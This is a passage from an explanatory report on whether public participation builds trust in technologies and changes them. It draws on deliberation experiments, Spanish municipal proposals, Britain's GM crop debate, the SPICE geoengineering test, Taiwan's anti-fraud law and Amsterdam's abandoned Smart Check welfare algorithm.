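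The Irish and Belgian results differ by more than chance would explain. Converted to a ten-point range, the Belgian losses are about 1.1 points for fairness and 0.9 for acceptance. The Irish estimates for an overruling by parliament are imprecise, but the largest losses within their margins of error are only about 0.2 and 0.4 points.

The scenarios could explain the difference. In Flanders, the same government asked for the advice and rejected it, which looks more like a broken promise. In Ireland, the overruled assembly had agreed with the reader, and some readers may have valued that support even though it changed nothing. The Belgian panel's recommendations were drawn at random, regardless of what the reader wanted. The Belgian sample also had too many men and too many older, educated and politically interested people, who may pay more attention to what a government does with advice.

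Both experiments measured reactions to a short text within minutes. In the Irish experiment, 22% of people couldn't say after reading whether there had been an assembly, and 40% couldn't recall the final decision, although the results were similar among those who remembered everything. Neither experiment tested whether a reasoned reply softens the reaction. Germann and colleagues add that nobody knows what happens when a government never answers at all, or ignores one assembly after another. Snohomish County may be an example of the first, since its council had apparently not voted on its assembly's recommendations by early December.

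A county that has already decided to buy the emergency-call software should therefore probably say so and explain why. Informing people at least doesn't lead them to expect the county to follow their advice.

### Trust in AI after participation

These experiments concerned basic income, climate policy, forests and transport, not AI. The results on fairness and acceptance may well apply to a council's decision about software, because they concern how an institution makes decisions, whatever the subject. But the experiments did not test whether participation makes people trust the software itself.

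The closest thing to direct evidence is WeBuildAI, which reported that participants came to see the food charity's allocation method as fairer. But the study had no comparison group, and the 15 people who finished it were judging a rule they had helped write. It also didn't ask the people who eat the food whether they trusted the result.

Other AI projects provide little evidence on whether participation builds trust. Huang and colleagues did not test whether users trust a chatbot more when they know that members of the public wrote its rules, and companies used their forums to ask which uses of AI people would accept. Anthropic's survey included questions about trust in AI companies, but a single survey can't show whether a forum or a public constitution would raise that trust.

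There is about as little evidence for public agencies. None of the studies of the Dutch algorithm register compared trust before and after people used it. No study seems to have tracked trust in an agency while residents helped decide about one of its algorithms, and compared it with trust among similar residents elsewhere. The claim that participation builds trust in AI is mostly extrapolated from experiments on other topics, in which people read about imaginary decisions.

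Trust in a technology may also work differently from trust in a transport budget, which people judge largely by what they hear about it. An emergency operator uses the software on every shift, and after a few hundred calls that experience will probably count for more than any jury's opinion. Callers never get that experience, so they have to rely on somebody else's judgement.

### When trust should fall

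Even good evidence that participation raises trust would not show that participation had worked, because people can trust a system without good grounds. If a jury finds that a system is unreliable, residents who hear about it should trust the system less.

Suppose a county tests two programs for its emergency-call centre. One recognises 95% of cardiac arrests and the other 60%. Before a jury publishes those figures, half of residents trust each program. Afterwards, 70% trust the first and 20% trust the second. The jury has helped residents tell the good program from the bad one, but average trust has dropped from 50% to 45%, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the jury had failed.

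Too much trust and too little both do harm. An operator who relies on the weaker program may stop listening for the cardiac arrests it misses, and one who distrusts the stronger program may ignore a correct warning. An agency that wants only acceptance will worry about distrust but has little reason to look for overreliance.

By this standard, the experiments give a mixed picture of the public's judgement. The Irish were right to lose confidence in a panel with 20 points too many opponents, because it is a poor guide to what a balanced group would have recommended. They seem to have reacted too strongly to a 5-point bias, because a fair lottery often produces a difference of that size. In Lapland, readers had some reason to think less of forest policy after learning that both a jury and forestry professionals had criticised it. The false belief about young forests was not a good reason, and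 the experiment can't show how much each contributed to their lower opinion.

The Finnish result is harder to judge. Himmelroos and colleagues distinguish warranted trust from selective trust, which people give to a body because it agrees with them. Their readers ignored balanced briefings and expert hearings, which are decent grounds for trusting a jury, and responded to a recommendation that most people would like. That looks like selective trust, but the readers had also read the jury's reasons, and it is sensible to judge a recommendation by its reasons.

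The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking the public to trust mini-publics at all. She argues that citizens should not "blindly defer" to a small group, because democracy requires that they themselves can be persuaded. Defenders reply that nobody has time to study every issue, and that a mini-public can be a trusted source of information, like a doctor or a consumer magazine. The defenders have a strong case on AI, since very few residents could test emergency-call software themselves.

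But deference requires a way to check the jury's judgment. Readers of a consumer magazine can see its test results and find out later whether the washing machine broke. Residents can do something similar only if the jury publishes the error rates it saw and the reasons of the members who disagreed, and the county then reports how many cardiac arrests the software missed.

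## Does participation change technologies and policies?

When a county does what a citizens' jury recommended, it may only be doing what it had already planned. Suppose residents make 20 recommendations about the county's emergency-call software, and staff had already been planning ten of them. The county carries out nine of those ten and two of the others. It can truthfully report that it adopted 55% of the recommendations, but the jury was responsible for at most two of the changes, and perhaps for none if the operators' union had been demanding the same two.

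Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Was the recommendation new, or had officials already planned it?
2. Did the commissioning body answer it in public, with reasons?
3. Did someone with the authority to do so adopt it?
4. Did the system or the rule then change?
5. Did the change last?

A recommendation that wasn't new can still be useful, for instance by protecting a plan that officials would otherwise have dropped under pressure, but this is much harder to show. A recommendation that passes all five questions may still have succeeded because of something else, so the order of events matters too. Snohomish County's recommendations have apparently not passed the second question yet.

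### What happened to 571 proposals in Spain

The best systematic evidence on adoption comes from Spanish local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 39 processes that municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. The processes included advisory councils, strategic plans and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a municipality's money. The researchers selected up to 20 proposals from each process and in 2014 used documents and 162 interviews to trace what had happened to them. They excluded proposals on which important informants contradicted each other, which left 571.

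Councils had fully carried out a little over a third of these proposals. They had altered or only partly carried out roughly half of the rest and dropped the others. Three of the 39 processes had none of their proposals fully carried out, and four had all of them. Councils in this sample therefore did not ignore everything residents said, contrary to a common suspicion.

The researchers then estimated how different features affected a proposal's chance of being carried out in full:

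| Feature | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Councils were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one. Processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information did better than those with none of these, perhaps because a council that pays for them already intends to listen. The municipality's size, wealth and experience with participation made no clear difference.

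Politicians and civil servants both fully supported 78% of the proposals. Together with the chances in the table, this implies that roughly nine in ten of the proposals carried out in full had full support from both groups. Font and colleagues think many of these would have happened anyway. The estimate may exaggerate the role of support, because it relies partly on interviews held three to seven years after the processes, and officials may remember favouring whatever their council ended up doing.

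The adoption rate may also be an overestimate. Badly run processes often leave no records, so they are less likely to appear in the sample, and many informants worked for the councils. Most proposals were modest, such as a walking trail or a business incubator. A demand to withdraw an algorithm that a department has spent years building would cost more and have fewer supporters in the town hall, so its chances of adoption would probably be well below average.

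### Britain's debate on GM crops

In 2002 the British government announced a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. It also ordered a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. The debate was called "GM Nation?", and for six weeks in the summer of 2003 anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. McCarthy, a journalist who covered the results, reported 675 meetings and more than 36,000 written responses. Some estimates of the number of meetings are as low as 400, according to Open University course material.

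FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that more than half of the participants in the debate on GM crops did not want them grown in Britain under any circumstances. Most participants had chosen to come, so the organisers also ran ten focus groups for people who knew little about the dispute. These people were more open-minded but still cautious, and they seemed to become more hostile as they learned more. Independent evaluators ran their own survey and agreed that concern was widespread, but they thought outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

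The government had promised to take the public's views into account alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told parliament that the government opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape under review, but approved a GM maize in principle, with conditions (Hansard, 2004).

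The two refusals matched what the public wanted, but the government had a separate reason for them. In 1998, four years before it announced the debate, it had agreed to hold field trials of how GM crops affect farmland wildlife. Beckett based the decisions on those trials, in which beet and oilseed rape did badly. Maize is the more informative case because the trial results favoured it but the public did not, and the government followed the trials.

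An opposition MP, John Whittingdale, asked what the point of the debate had been if ministers then ignored it. Beckett replied that the advisory commission which proposed it had intended it to explore people's concerns and questions, never to serve as a referendum. She described the remit fairly, and her answer shows how little the government had committed to by promising to take views "into account".

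The debate may have had more effect on the conditions for growing GM crops. Beckett proposed a legally backed code of practice for farmers who grow GM crops near others, and promised to consult on compensation for neighbouring farmers, paid for by the GM industry. Both measures addressed worries the public had raised, but the advisory commission had also recommended the code.

Three weeks later the German company Bayer, the only one with permission to grow the maize in Britain, gave up its plans to do so, as Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports. Most participants therefore got the outcome they wanted, although the government had not adopted their advice. Judging the debate only by what was growing in British fields in 2005 would greatly overestimate its influence.

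England has since loosened part of the law. In November 2025 it opened a new route for "precision-bred" plants, whose genetic changes could also have come from ordinary breeding, as Turchi and Cerfonteyn describe in *Precision Breeding Regulations Now Live*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still apply the older rules to these plants, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *United Kingdom*.

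### The SPICE balloon

The GM debate began after companies had developed the crops, whereas a British project on cooling the climate involved the public during the research. The project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), started in 2010 and studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect enough sunlight to offset some global warming. Its engineers wanted to test part of the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The 150 litres they planned to spray could not have affected the climate, but critics objected to what the test might lead to.

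The public research councils that funded SPICE required the team to pass a "stage gate", a review by an independent panel, before running the test. According to slides held by the National Academies, the panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. The councils also asked for a public dialogue to inform the decision, as Parkhill and Pidgeon note in their report on it.

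Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) found in *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* that almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test proceed, but very few were comfortable with ever using stratospheric aerosols. A survey with questions only about the test would have found strong support and missed this discomfort with the technology itself.

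The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in 2012 and gave two reasons, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*: there was no international agreement on how to govern such research, and two people involved had applied for a patent on the hose system before the project began. The rest of the team learned of the application only about a year into the project. CSPO's *Exploring Democratic Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research* attributes the delay to concerns about governance and the cancellation to intellectual property.

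Participants had been willing to allow the test, so its cancellation does not show that the researchers were following their wishes. The stage gate probably mattered more than the dialogue, because if the balloon had flown on schedule, it might have done so before the team had dealt with the patent.

SPICE had a longer-lasting effect on how funders treat research. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) drew partly on the project to set out four duties: to anticipate consequences, examine one's own assumptions, include outsiders and respond to what they say. Britain's engineering research council adopted a version of the framework. This change passes the last three questions of the test, but the idea came from the researchers and funders who designed the oversight, and the members of the public who discussed the balloon had not asked for it.

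### Taiwan's law on online fraud

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, held an online deliberation on information integrity. Fake investment adverts that used the faces of well-known people were spreading on social media. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 of the volunteers to resemble the population. They met for a day in small video groups. The ideas they supported included checking who is behind an advert and making platforms share liability for losses from fraudulent adverts.

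The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May, and parliament passed it on 12 July. The law requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose who places and pays for adverts, and in some cases makes them liable for victims' losses. Supporters of deliberation can therefore cite a law passed within four months of a citizens' proposal.

But parliament had already adopted the main idea in 2023, when it amended the law on investment advice so that platforms could share liability for losses if they failed to take down fake investment adverts. The 2024 law extended that approach to fraud in general. Officials may well also have been drafting these provisions before the participants met, since a bill that reaches the cabinet in May has usually been in preparation for some time.

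The deliberation could still have helped the bill pass. In 2022 Taiwan's communications regulator shelved a much broader bill on online platforms after an outcry about free speech, which gave ministers a good reason to find out what kind of regulation people would accept. Evidence of public support is very useful to a government in that position, even when the policy isn't new. Comparing drafts from before and after the March meeting would show whether the participants also changed the bill's content.

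The rule did change, and the ministry has enforced it. In May 2025 it fined Meta NT$1 million for adverts that did not fully disclose who placed and paid for them.

### Why Amsterdam dropped Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each application for welfare benefits and sends any that look suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm meant to eventually replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. Trained on 3,400 past investigations, it gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefit claims.

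Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the members advised the city to stop the experiment. They argued that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

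At a 3% fraud rate, 30 of 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A hypothetical program that caught 20 of those and wrongly flagged only 5% of honest applicants would still send investigators after about 49 honest people. It would also have scored the other 931 applicants, nearly all of them honest.

The city removed age and some other variables after hearing from the members, but it continued with the project. Leaving out sensitive variables did not make the algorithm fair. Smart Check did not use nationality, yet in a May 2022 run, its first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team then changed the weights of past cases in the training data, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

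In 2023 the city piloted the algorithm on almost 1,600 real applications, which a human also reviewed. This time the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality. The journalists report that it also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. But Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, though the test for bias was inconclusive. Both accounts say the city could not rule out discrimination.

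In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped it later that month. The elected city council agreed in April 2024.

The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but the pilot is the more likely reason it did. Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias" and that other parties would rightly have objected. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure. If the pilot had shown equal treatment, the city would probably have carried on, as it did when the adjusted model passed its tests. The council members' main objection, that it was wrong to score every applicant to catch a few, would still have applied.

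Their warnings may have made officials more willing to treat bias as a reason to stop. The national childcare benefits scandal would have done so too. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with a "crucial role" in the development phase. That is reasonable for the team's removal of variables, but much less so for the end of the project.

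Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, soon after it dropped the algorithm. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. Nothing suggests that the city was punishing its critics. But it went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it no longer had a permanent committee of recipients to press for improvement.

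The table applies the five questions to the main recommendation or answer in each case, with two for Amsterdam.

| Recommendation | New? | Answered? | Adopted? | System or rule changed? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: no early growing of GM crops | Partly, as ministers knew of the unease | Yes, in parliament | Not for maize | No maize planted, because Bayer withdrew | Yes, for GM maize |
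| SPICE: let the balloon test proceed | No, the team had planned it | Unclear | No | The leader cancelled the test for other reasons | Yes |
| Taiwan: check advertisers and make platforms liable | Mostly not | Yes, through the bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Amsterdam: remove suspect variables | Yes, for at least some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the project ended |
| Amsterdam: stop Smart Check | Yes | The city went ahead | Not until 20 months later | Yes, after the pilot | Yes, so far |

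Of the cases in the table, the removal of the variables is the clearest success for participants, though a modest one. Participants achieved at least as much in two cases from earlier sections. The Swiss redesigned their e-ID after a binding vote, and Anthropic took a disability principle from its public constitution and added it to Claude's.

### Is earlier better?

Critics of the GM debate thought it came too late. Open University course material quotes the complaint that such exercises are "too late to alter the developmental trajectories of a technology". By 2003 companies had spent years on these crops, and ministers could only permit or refuse each variety. The question of what sort of crop British farmers needed was no longer open. The critics called for "upstream" engagement, which means involving the public before the important choices are made.

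Involving the public early runs into a difficulty that the British writer David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change before anyone knows what it will do, but by the time its effects are clear, people rely on it and have invested in it, so it is hard to change. SPICE's participants were consulted early enough to be asked about the idea of dimming sunlight itself, but they had to judge a technology that did not exist, for use in a future nobody could describe to them. They accepted the test but were uncomfortable with its purpose, which was a sensible response but gave the engineers little to act on.

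The recipients in Amsterdam saw Smart Check about two years after work began. By then the city had settled what the algorithm was for, so they could only help choose its variables or object to it entirely. De Zwart later asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. In 2019 that would have been a serious alternative and easy to consider. The elected city council learned of Smart Check even later, in the month the pilot was due to start.

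These cases can't prove that early participation has more influence, because they differ in too many other ways, and SPICE's early dialogue did not decide what happened to the test. The argument for early participation is mostly common sense about sunk costs. Asking people repeatedly avoids having to choose a single moment. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes a panel of residents that Amsterdam set up in 2024 to work with the developers of an image-recognition system throughout research and development. Its members can discuss the system's purpose first and its error rates once these are known. The risk is that after a year of working with the developers, members may start to think like them.

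### Choosing the convenient recommendations

Amsterdam accepted the changes that let its project continue but set aside the advice that would have ended it. Beckett similarly offered rules on GM crops to people who mostly didn't want the crops. Both cases fit the pattern in Spain, where councils favour proposals that are cheap and don't change existing policy.

Selective adoption is sometimes justified. Residents can ask for things that are illegal, unaffordable or in conflict with each other. Font and colleagues accept that a council may have sound reasons to reject or alter a proposal, but they consider it crucial that councils explain those reasons in public.

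Partial adoption does more harm when an institution cites it as a sign of approval. Amsterdam could truthfully say that it had changed Smart Check in response to feedback from benefit recipients. Anyone who read only that would think the recipients had approved of the algorithm, when they had told the city to abandon it.

Institutions would report adoption rates more honestly if they separated the recommendations they had already planned to carry out from the rest. In the example of the emergency-call software, the county would report that it adopted nine out of ten recommendations it had already planned and two out of ten of the others. These figures would be credible only if the county had published its plans before the jury met, because officials could otherwise decide afterwards which recommendations to count as already planned.

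### Does participation slow innovation?

Companies and scientists often worry that involving the public delays useful technology. No systematic study seems to have compared similar technologies developed with and without participation. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, several of which are weaker evidence than they appear.

Bayer complained that the British government's conditions on its maize meant "yet another open-ended period of delay" and would make the five-year-old variety unprofitable. Delay can clearly ruin a product with a short commercial life, but Beckett tied the conditions to the wildlife trials and to the EU's withdrawal of a weedkiller. The six weeks of public debate took place while the government was waiting for the trial results. Elliot Morley, the environment minister, replied to Bayer that the strict rules applied throughout the EU and that the government's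 own study had forecast little short-term commercial benefit from GM crops in Britain.

Plant scientists have a stronger complaint about gene editing. Turchi and Cerfonteyn quote Sophien Kamoun, who had to wait a decade after first using the technique on plants before England had rules that suited it. But the restrictive European rules date from 2001, before the national debate, so participation didn't create them. Public hostility may have made politicians slower to change them, but nobody has measured this effect.

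The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. If it had followed the recipients' advice in March 2022, it would have saved some of that money and 20 months of work. But it would also have learned less, because the pilot showed that an algorithm can pass its tests and still be biased in use.

Participation saves time overall only if it prevents failures often enough. Suppose a jury takes four months, and a project that fails without one wastes two years. The jury saves time on average if it reduces the chance of such a failure by more than about 17 percentage points (4 months divided by 24). An agency that has often abandoned software projects should find a jury easy to justify on these grounds, but one buying a well-tested product might not.

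That sum includes only the agency's time. If the emergency-call software would catch 30 cardiac arrests a year that operators now miss, a four-month delay would leave about ten of them undetected. If the software would distract operators into missing more, the same delay would protect callers. The county can't know which is true until it tests the software, and it could hold the jury during the test, when it would be waiting for results anyway.
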